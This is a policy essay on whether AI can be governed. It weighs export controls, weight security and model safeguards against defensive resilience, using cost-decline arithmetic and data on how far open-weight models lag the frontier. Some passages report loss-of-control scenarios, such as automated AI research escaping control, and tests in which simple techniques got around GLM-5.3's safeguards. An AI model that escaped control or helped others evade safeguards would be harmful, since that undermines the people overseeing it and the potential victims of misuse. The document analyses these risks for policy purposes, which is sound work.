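# How Verdicts on AI's Governability Steer the Choice Between Restriction and Defense

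## What a governability verdict is, and the two kinds of strategy it points to

Artificial intelligence systems that write software and answer expert questions in biology can also help people break into computer networks and, some researchers fear, might help them make a pathogen. Proposals for dealing with these risks fall into two broad groups. Restriction regimes are rules and institutions, such as export controls on chips, licenses for developers, treaties and an international inspectorate, that limit who can build, obtain or use a capability. People who favor a defensive strategy accept that a capability will spread to some extent and try to reduce the harm it does, for instance by repairing vulnerable software before attackers find the flaws. The choice between the two often rests on an earlier governability verdict, which is a judgment about whether public authority can effectively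 limit the building, spread or use of advanced AI at all.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a plan modeled on Cold War nuclear policy. Part of the plan is nonproliferation, meaning restriction that limits how many actors have a dangerous capability. States would track advanced AI chips, protect the most capable models from theft and push AI companies to block malicious users. These measures target terrorist groups and small pariah states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think secrecy would fail against a rival superpower, so they rely instead on deterrence based on each side's ability to sabotage the other's AI projects.

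A month later, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took the opposite position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argued that nonproliferation is not feasible to enforce because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, the cost of building them keeps falling, and malicious actors can ignore a licensing rule. They want policymakers to reject nonproliferation and focus instead on resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm. In a 2026 essay for the same institute, they argued that if restriction can delay the spread of a capability by only a few months, the urgent priority is to prepare for when it is widely available.

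Part of this disagreement is about whom restrictions are meant to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a nation state can easily afford to train a leading model, but for a plan aimed at terrorists, the relevant objection is their point about falling costs. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that nonproliferation is no permanent answer to malicious use, and value it partly because it gives governments time to build resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to nonproliferation even if it worked, because they think concentrating AI in a few companies exposes everyone to the same flaw in the same model. Both arguments depend heavily, but not entirely, on the verdict about governability.

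"Diffusion" has two meanings in this debate, which causes some confusion. One is the adoption of AI by businesses and public bodies, which Narayanan and Kapoor are known for claiming is slow. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that claim. The other meaning, which is the one that matters for governability, is the spread of a capability to more users, whether by sale, copying, theft or independent development. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this spread to be fast, and they note that an attacker does not have to reorganize a company before doing damage.

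### Models, weights and compute

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn inputs into outputs. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it responds. Developers set these by training the model, which means running huge amounts of data through specialized chips. Training compute is the amount of computation this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Only a small number of organizations therefore build frontier models, the most capable that exist at a given time.

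Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. The weights of the top downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Many proposals for restriction concentrate on training because a training run that size is much harder to hide than a copied file.

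How developers release a model determines how much control they keep over it. A hosted model stays on the developer's computers, and users reach it through an app or through a programming interface (API) that lets their own software send it requests. The developer can therefore filter what goes in and out, close an account, or fix a fault for everyone at once. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers can study such models, poorly funded groups can adapt them to neglected languages, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. But users can also remove the safeguards with a little further training, and nobody can recall the weights. Taking down the download page stops casual users but doesn't affect copies already downloaded. If someone stole a hosted model's weights, the developer would lose control in much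 the same way.

The harms fall into two classes that call for different measures. Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system. Loss of control is harm from systems that act against their operators' intentions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways it could happen. Institutions might hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they can no longer take them back, or automated AI research might advance faster than its safeguards. Someone might also deliberately release a dangerous autonomous system, which would be both misuse and loss of control.

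### Three questions inside one verdict

Barnett gives the most exact definition of a favorable verdict. Governments keep the option of restraint if they could still impose sufficient restrictions once they came to believe that further frontier development posed unacceptable risks. Because the definition is conditional, a lack of political will in a given year does not refute a favorable verdict. Barnett does count politics among the things that could remove the capacity to restrict, including rival states that refuse inspection and economies that have come to depend on AI, so two people can agree on every technical fact and still reach different verdicts.

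A verdict may also hold only for a time. Barnett lists fifteen developments that could take the option away from governments. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including continued progress in training methods and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, and four as reversible, including the political influence of AI companies. He adds that nobody knows where the points of no return lie. "AI can be governed" might therefore be true in one year and false three years later, without any visible event marking the change.

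The larger trouble with the phrase is that it can answer at least three separate questions.

Once a capability exists, its spread is nearly impossible to limit if the model's weights are public. If the model is hosted, limiting the spread depends on how well the developer guards the weights and how soon someone else builds an equivalent. Even where governments can't contain a capability, they may be able to limit how it is used. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) cites the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyber operations. Neither country could stop the other from acquiring the means to steal it.

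**Can anyone limit the advance of the frontier?** Barnett thinks governments could still limit it through an international ban on training above a set amount of compute, with the world's AI chips gathered into monitored data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt, because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify compliance, but they do expect the threat of sabotage to delay the most dangerous projects. They are the best-known advocates of nonproliferation, and they hold that states can keep weapons-grade AI from terrorists but will not agree to stop building it.

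**Can people keep control of the AI systems themselves?** This question is about how the systems behave, so even perfect export controls would not settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control, and treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem. Hendrycks and colleagues consider today's individual systems reasonably controllable, but think that fully automated AI research, run at full speed, would probably escape control by default. A pessimistic answer can discourage the research that would test it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) says that almost no one has studied how to handle loss-of-control incidents because of an assumption that nobody could manage them, and cites recent work suggesting that rigorous security engineering could reduce the danger.

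Someone who declares AI ungovernable may have only one of these questions in mind, and the strategy that follows depends on which.

### Where restriction and defense act

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI and other institutions, divides the path from an AI system to the damage it causes into five steps. Both kinds of strategy can be placed along this path. In development, someone creates a capability. In diffusion, it becomes available to various users. In use, someone operates the system in a way that could cause harm. Initial harm is the first damaging event, and impact is what follows, in lives, money or national security. The paper's running example is spear phishing, in which someone sends fraudulent messages tailored to a particular person.

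| Step | In the phishing case | A measure that acts at this step | Kind of strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a general-purpose model that can write persuasive, personal messages | Train the model to refuse suspicious requests | Restriction |
| Diffusion | A criminal gains access to the model | Offer it only through an API and remove customers who break the terms | Restriction |
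| Use | The criminal automates messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer | Make staff names and contact details harder to obtain | Defense |
| Initial harm | An employee falls for a message and the criminal reaches sensitive files | Train staff, flag suspect messages, let very few people open those files | Defense |
| Impact | The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses | Plant false documents among the real ones | Defense |

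Bernardi and colleagues call measures at the first two steps "capability-modifying". This class is slightly wider than restriction by public authority because it includes a company's decisions about its own product. They call measures at the last three steps adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected damage without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread. Climate policy has the same division between cutting emissions and building sea walls.

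The definition shows why a pessimistic verdict on spread pushes people toward defense. If nobody can affect the first two steps, effort can still change the outcome only at the remaining three. Bernardi and colleagues reason this way. As the cost of developing advanced AI falls, they argue, oversight would have to reach ever smaller actors, which they consider difficult and undesirable. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues similarly that the prospect of wider access makes societal resilience necessary. Both works recommend defense as a complement to restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and recommend it as a replacement. To support that, they need a second premise, that restriction is harmful or at least crowds out something better.

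Narayanan and Kapoor also use the example of phishing, which suits their case well. They observe that no single task in the attack is malicious. Reading public profiles is ordinary, and so is writing a persuasive email. The model cannot tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, because the criminal's plan exists only in the criminal's own software. A model strict enough to stop the attack would also refuse a lot of honest work, whereas an email filter or a secure browser catches the message no matter who wrote it. The argument is weaker when the request itself makes the danger clear, such as a request for help making a pathogen more lethal. Refusing that kind of request hinders honest users less, though it still hinders virologists somewhat.

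Loss of control fits the chain less well because, as Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge, in some cases there may be no user. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the defenses that work against criminals, such as hardened infrastructure, to work against a misbehaving system too. That holds if the damage happens in stages and someone can still respond. In the worst cases that Barnett and Hendrycks describe, defenders might be able to do very little at the later steps.

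### The nuclear and encryption precedents

Advocates of restriction most often cite the control of nuclear weapons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for international control of AI computing power, ranks the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance with the treaty, among the strongest precedents available. A bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to produce. Inspectors therefore keep accounts of nuclear material, visit sites and use surveillance to verify that none of it goes into weapons (U.S. Department of Energy, 2021). The IAEA (2025) reports that it applied these safeguards in 190 states in 2024 and carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities. Klyman and Piliero add that power stations can run without bomb-grade fuel, which allows a clear line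 between civil and military work, and that reactors and centrifuges are hard to move across a border unnoticed. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from this history that states which control a scarce input can limit who gets the weapon, and that bitter rivals will cooperate to keep it from terrorists. Skeptics of restriction accept much of this. Kapoor and Narayanan call the regime at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is a real physical bottleneck, but they stress that it has required decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation.

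Their own precedent is encryption, the scrambling of data so that only the holder of a key can read it. The US government once argued that encryption software would let criminals communicate beyond the reach of the police. It imposed export controls and proposed that every product contain a back door for the authorities. It also opened a criminal investigation, under the Arms Export Control Act, of a programmer who had released such software. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and electronic commerce. Kapoor and Narayanan take the episode as a warning against imposing exceptional controls whenever a new technology looks dangerous, since that technology may turn out to be what keeps people safe. The T-shirts also suggest that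 a government struggles to confine something people can write down and copy. But in their account, courts and officials ended the controls, so the episode is evidence about legitimacy at least as much as about technical feasibility. They also mention a contrasting case, in which Americans accepted a lasting expansion of federal surveillance after the invention of dynamite and the terrorism that came with it.

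## How fast AI capabilities spread and how much delay restriction can buy

Each year it costs more to build the most capable AI system, but less to build one as good as the previous year's best. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to nonproliferation relies heavily on this second trend, and its strength depends on how fast the cost falls. A licensing rule could hold for a generation if the cost of a dangerous capability halved every decade, but the actual decline is many times faster.

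### Why one cost rises while the other falls

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the usual account of how AI capabilities spread. Developers get more performance for their money over time because newer chips do more operations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result. A given level of performance therefore takes less money to reach, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). A given sum also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders advance too (the performance effect).

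Pilz and colleagues illustrate how capabilities spread with a large developer, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with a given capability. As training becomes more efficient, the large developer reaches that capability first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large developer has moved well beyond it. The example keeps every budget constant, which understates the leader's advantage. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year.

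The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses this pattern to separate two kinds of target. A frontier target is whichever systems are most capable at the time, while a fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. She argues that export controls on chips are useless for stopping someone from running eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build the cluster of hundreds of thousands that a frontier model requires.

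Toner uses a comparison with nuclear weapons to argue that restricting a fixed level of AI capability would become more invasive and less effective over time. If a bomb needed less uranium every year, inspectors could start with the enrichment plants but would end up scrutinizing anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium. She applies this argument only to misuse by people, not to loss of control, where she is much less confident that society could adapt.

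### The arithmetic of delay

A simple model puts numbers on the problem. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability costs C₀ today, and that the cost falls by a factor of r each year. After t years the price is C₀ divided by r to the power t. An actor with a budget of B can afford it once the price has come down to B, which happens after

t = ln(C₀/B) / ln(r) years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Now suppose that a control makes the work m times as expensive for this actor, perhaps because it has to buy smuggled chips. Putting mC₀ in place of C₀ lengthens the wait by

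ln(m) / ln(r) years.

If a capability costs $100 million when it first appears, a group that can spend $1 million waits 4.2 years for it when the cost falls threefold each year (r = 3) and 2 years when it falls tenfold (r = 10). A control that triples the group's costs adds 1 year to the wait in the slower case and about half a year in the faster one.

The second formula includes neither the starting cost nor the budget, so a control that triples costs delays a rich company and a poor gang by the same amount of time. Returns also diminish steeply. At r = 10, raising the cost tenfold adds one year of delay, and adding two years requires a hundredfold increase. Slowing the decline in cost is much more effective. Reducing r from 10 to 3 more than doubles the wait, whatever the budget. This fits Barnett's view that governments wanting to hold AI back for more than a few months would probably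 have to restrict some research as well as training. If the group's budget doubles every year, the 4.2-year wait at r = 3 shrinks to 2.6 years.

How large is r? Researchers usually estimate how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of performance is falling. Multiplying that rate by the improvement in chips gives the fall in cost. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the improvement in chips at about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year.

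Estimates of how fast the compute requirement falls differ widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the requirement halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. Bengio and colleagues give a range of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found values from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but warns that the method is quite unreliable. Barnett cites figures as high as 60.

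| Yearly fall in compute needed | r, with cheaper chips included | Wait from $100 million to $1 million | Delay from tripling the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (Bengio and colleagues, low end) | 3 | 4.2 years | 12 months |
| 2.7× (the 231 language models) | 4 | 3.3 years | 9 months |
| 6× (Bengio and colleagues, high end) | 9 | 2.1 years | 6 months |
| 10× (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median) | 15 | 1.7 years | 5 months |
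| 60× (highest figure cited by Barnett) | 90 | 1.0 years | 3 months |

For modern models, *From AGI to ASI* cites an estimate of about 6, which makes r about 9. That is a reasonable current figure, though 3 and 15 are both defensible. Older data on dollar costs suggest a lower value. Pilz and colleagues report that the price of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of roughly 3.8 a year.

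All of these estimates track general performance on tests, and the cost of a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or slower. Outsiders may also not benefit fully from better algorithms, because leading developers have become reluctant to publish their methods. Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that improvements spread mainly when employees changed companies.

### Ways around the training bill

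The formula describes an actor who has to train the model from scratch, and few attackers would need to. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone else can skip the cost of training. So can anyone who steals the weights, and Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. These actors pay only to run the model, and that cost falls faster than the cost of training one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites price declines of 9 to 900 times a year for a fixed capability, partly because developers put extra compute into training to make models cheaper to run.

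A developer can also train its model on the outputs of another company's model, which is called distillation. American companies accuse Chinese ones of depending on it. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and others strengthened their defenses against distillation, and Chinese developers went more than two months without a flagship release. Some observers took this as proof of that dependence. The Chinese commentator 佘宗明 (She Zongming, 2026) disagrees in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, citing Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in October. It improved on its predecessor even though the defenses were already in place. Moonshot credits the predecessor's own gains to an architecture it developed itself. But the timing of the October release is weak evidence, because a company could have collected the outputs before the defenses went up.

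A model can gain abilities even after it is finished. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three sources of such gains. Two of them are longer computation on each problem and scaffolds, which are software that connects a model to tools and organizes its work. One technique for extending computation raised a small open-weight model from the Qwen family to the level of o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, a language model equipped with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. Several outside teams have since built systems that help find vulnerabilities. Users need some expertise to build a good scaffold but very little to copy a published one.

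Goemans and colleagues' last source is restricted data or equipment, such as a government's file of undisclosed software flaws. They cite research in which specialized data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. If the compute needed falls tenfold each year, that gain equals three years of ordinary progress. However, few actors have such data or equipment, and outsiders can't easily measure how much it adds.

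The original developer can also improve an old model. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from further training. Zhipu advertised GLM-5.3 as having "emergent cyber capabilities". A rule that applied only when someone trained a new base model would not have covered GLM-5.3.

For some harms, the models are already small enough that computing power hardly matters. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a paper from the RAND research institute, analyzed over 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for a modest score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then used real cases to estimate how much computing power disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns need. Ten older data-center chips, which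 together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would provide more than the upper estimate for any of the campaigns. The ordinary business and academic work he profiled needed more computing power than any campaign, so a threshold low enough to stop the campaigns would block that work first. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small can carry out the campaigns. The models are also a long way from being able to engineer a pathogen.

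### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Published weights are the widest of these shortcuts, so the lag of open-weight models behind hosted ones is the best available measure of how long a new capability stays out of general reach. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this lag with an index that places models from different years on one scale. He takes an open model's score and finds the first day a publicly available proprietary model reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, 2026. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because it grows daily until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was about six months behind.

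The reported lag is longer in cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026 (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The estimate uses an index that combines cybersecurity benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists GLM-5.3 at 160, between closed models from March (157) and April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

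Part of the difference between three months and six or seven comes from when the lag was measured. GLM-5.3 was only four or five months behind when Zhipu announced it, but Epoch AI took its measurement about two months later, before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Raschka's method could also have given a long lag in October. The earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and Moonshot had scheduled that release for the end of July. If Moonshot kept to that date and no other open model overtook K3, the overall lag in mid-October was almost six months.

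The rest seems to be a real difference between skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Kimi performed about as well on three simulated networks as a closed model from June, which came out roughly five months before Kimi's weights. The same open model can therefore be two months behind in general and five months behind at hacking. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short exercises that test a single skill and almost seven months behind on an attack on a simulated corporate network. The attack requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes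 from fewer tests.

Developers can also train toward well-known tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public test data, but by eight to ten months on those with private test data. If the private tests are the better guide, the popular indexes make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Release dates can also understate the gap. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* points out that Z.ai probably ships a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, so the American companies' unreleased models are further ahead than the public record shows. Raschka gives the same caveat about his own figures.

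These lags are far shorter than the two to four years in the worked example because the companies that publish weights are large developers. A group with $1 million only has to wait until a developer with a far larger budget publishes a model, not until it can train one for that sum. At r = 9, a control that tripled those companies' costs would still add six months, about doubling the present cyber lag. But it would have to reach every developer able and willing to publish, since the first to do so ends the wait for everyone.

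### From a lag on tests to a lag in danger

An open model can match a closed one on a benchmark and still be less useful to a criminal. AISI's simulated networks in July had no active defenders and did not penalize attackers for setting off alarms. The open models also tended to fall further behind as tasks grew longer, and serious attacks are long. AISI also warns that its results cover only cybersecurity, so they provide no estimate of the lag for biological weapons.

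The lag can also overstate how long people are safe. An attacker who gets past a hosted model's safeguards faces no lag, and an open model's safeguards may not be much of an obstacle. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated tests, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques all failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM's developer, Zhipu. AISI, which has no such stake, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open models. The open models were also cheaper to use. A long run on a simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with either of AISI's closed comparison models.

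A model several months behind the frontier may already be good enough to produce working cyberattacks. Software companies often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker can work backward from the fix to the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI had placed six to seven months behind the frontier, do this with the Firefox browser. The model produced working attacks on six releases, each needing only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 apiece.

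For a given capability, the gap between openly available models and the frontier matters mainly for forecasting when open models will have that capability. AISI found in December that the gap in cyber skills had broadly held since July, while openly available models had become more skilled. With a steady five-month lag, these models gain each new capability five months after frontier models do.

### What the time is worth

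A few months of delay prevents the attacks that would have happened in those months. Any further benefit depends on how people use the time. Toner objects to permanent nonproliferation but favors keeping the most capable models private for a while, because this gives people longer to prepare, a period she calls an adaptation buffer. She also warns that this period may be too short if AI advances very fast, or if operators of power grids and similar systems find it very hard to overhaul their security.

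Automated hacking gives one example of how such a delay can be used. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. It held the model back from general release and gave access to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Four months later, in August, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, which has strong capabilities of the same kind. That was enough time to find many flaws, but users aren't protected until they install the fixes, and the Firefox attacks worked in the interval between discovery and installation. Another six months of restriction would help Firefox's users most if Mozilla, its developer, spent them learning to deliver fixes faster.

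## Controls on chips, model weights and access

An outsider who wants a dangerous AI capability can train a model, steal one, misuse a hosted one or download one that its developer has published. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes a nonproliferation plan with a control for each of the first three routes, which it calls compute security, information security and AI security. For published weights, the plan relies on states agreeing to prohibit the most dangerous releases.

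### Compute security

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips the way they treat enriched uranium. Anyone selling high-end chips would apply for a license identifying the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Sellers with a good record might be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centers to check that the declared chips were still there. Tamper-evident cameras would monitor the sites between visits, and satellite images would reveal undeclared sites. Officials would also verify the disposal of obsolete chips to prevent secret resale.

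Manufacturers could add checks through firmware, the low-level software built into a chip. A chip can estimate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometers by timing signals to several known landmarks, and this is usually precise enough to identify the country it is in. It could then shut down if moved across a border without permission. It could also require regular renewal of a digital license, or block connections to chips outside an approved list. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

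The plan assumes that few companies can make the chips, so a government can find every major seller. It also assumes that computing power largely determines what a model can do, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the two. Both assumptions hold best for frontier training. A group that already has a model's weights needs only a few chips to run it, and no inventory is accurate enough to account for every handful of chips. Compute security can therefore stop a small state from building its own frontier model, but it does little against a terrorist cell that has obtained someone else's weights.

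### Information security

Information security protects a model's weights and the research ideas behind it. The developer would do most of the work, limiting access to employees who need it and watching for insiders who might leak. Governments would help vet job applicants and tell developers what intelligence agencies know about hackers' methods.

Hendrycks and colleagues want security good enough to stop well-funded terrorist groups and employees who would release weights on principle. They do not try to stop a superpower's spies, because that could take years and companies would lose many of their researchers. At least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. Hendrycks and colleagues also think that publishing weights that could help make weapons of mass destruction could be far worse than losing them to a rival state, because terrorists could then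 use the weights too.

This control depends on a company being able to keep its model weights secret from everyone except the strongest states. That seems achievable for a single company, but it accomplishes little if another company publishes an equivalent model. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as skilled as an expert virologist. Keeping weights secret in one country works only if other governments stop their own developers from publishing equivalent models.

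### AI security

AI security limits what people can do with a hosted model. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and runs filters that check the requests and the answers. It can also verify who its customers are. A new anonymous account would get the strictest safeguards. A virologist with a legitimate need could get fuller access after a check, and lose it after any attempt at misuse. Governments would test the safeguards, partly because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified.

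If the safeguards hold, these measures stop people who have neither the skill to do the work alone nor a model of their own. The evidence that safeguards hold is mixed but has improved. Hendrycks and colleagues cite systems that withstood tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded. The tests of GLM-5.3 and Claude described earlier suggest that results depend heavily on the developer. Identity checks are less developed. When the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep two models from foreigners, the company could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

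Hendrycks and colleagues oppose government licensing of AI developers because, they argue, good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They would instead presume a developer partly responsible when someone uses its model to cause serious harm, which would give the developer a reason to keep improving its safeguards. The US government seems to have moved closer to licensing. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) describes a de facto licensing system for AI models. The Trump administration had not published the system's framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

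### The November 2026 rule on remote access

US export controls on chips are the most developed form of compute security, and they are aimed mainly at China. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states, and rely on deterrence to restrain China. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar said the latest rule would help protect America's lead in the AI race.

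Before that rule, Chinese companies could rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, had decided in 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, and it repeated that view in 2014. The law firm Wiley traces this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, McQue (2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a data center company with an office in Singapore, sold Chinese companies this kind of access. The chips in such an arrangement stay where they are supposed to be, so location tracking would not expose it and an inspector would need the customer list.

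The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) describes its purpose as preventing companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains several features that make the rule harder to evade:

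- It also applies when someone resells the chips or changes their use after the original export.
- Data centers that pool their resources over a network count as one.
- Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a license because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for qualifying American companies.
- Data centers that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days to get a license, or they may face restrictions on future chip exports.

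"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how much computation a set of chips can do. BIS gives the Nvidia H200, a powerful data-center chip, as an example of one rated below 21,000 units, so it takes more than 570 of them to exceed the threshold. A frontier model needs only a few chips to run, but Barnett thinks training one may take 10,000 or more. The rule can therefore obstruct the training of a leading model in a rented data center while still letting a Chinese company rent enough chips to run one. Splitting a large training run across several sites would not necessarily avoid the rule, because sites that work together closely enough to share the job would probably count as linked.

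Chip policy also depends on the U.S. government's priorities at the time. In January 2026, ten months before it tightened the rules on renting, BIS relaxed its policy on shipping H200-class chips to China. It began reviewing applications case by case if they met certain conditions, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

### What the rule might do to release schedules

Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule may not cause a total loss, because it permits rentals below the threshold and lets data centers apply for licenses. The 90-day deadline is not until February 2027.

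The forecast still gives a rough sense of scale. Suppose Moonshot were the only company publishing leading weights, and each of its models came out two months behind the frontier, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did. With a release every six months, the lag would grow from two months to eight before the next model appeared, for an average of five. With a release every twelve months, it would grow from two months to fourteen, for an average of eight. Doubling the interval would thus add about three months to the average lag. The increase would be smaller if other developers filled some of the gap, as they would in practice, but it could be larger if Moonshot had less computing power and its new models were further behind at release.

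It is hard to tell how much of the current slowdown comes from chips. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delay of Zhipu's GLM-5.5 both to the new rule and to American companies' defenses against distillation. The article appeared a week after the rule took effect, so the rule can hardly be the main cause unless data centers or developers acted in advance. The defenses had been in place longer. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes simultaneous pressure from the US government and American rivals. If the defenses against distillation mattered more than chips, much of the delay came from private companies protecting their own products.

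Through this chain of effects, a control can delay misuse by criminals it does not directly affect. Few criminals could train a frontier model, but many could download one from Moonshot or Zhipu. By slowing those two companies, the rule slows everyone who depends on their published weights, even though BIS did not write it for that purpose.

### Brittleness, concentration and intrusion

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that relying on nonproliferation makes a society brittle, because the protection disappears if someone leaks a model's weights or an adversary learns to train an equivalent model. They add that focusing on restriction draws attention away from defenses closer to the point of attack, which would keep working even then.

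Hendrycks and colleagues answer that they never rely on one measure. They compare their controls to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in the others. The comparison is fair for the measures within AI security, since a request has to get past the model's training and then the filters. But it is misleading for the three main controls together, because an attacker does not have to beat all three. Someone who steals the weights bypasses the filters and needs very few chips.

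Suppose each of the three controls independently stops nine attempts out of ten. An attacker who had to get past all three would succeed once in a thousand attempts, but one who needed to get past only one, and could try each once, would have a 27 percent chance of success. Published weights add another route that none of the three controls closes.

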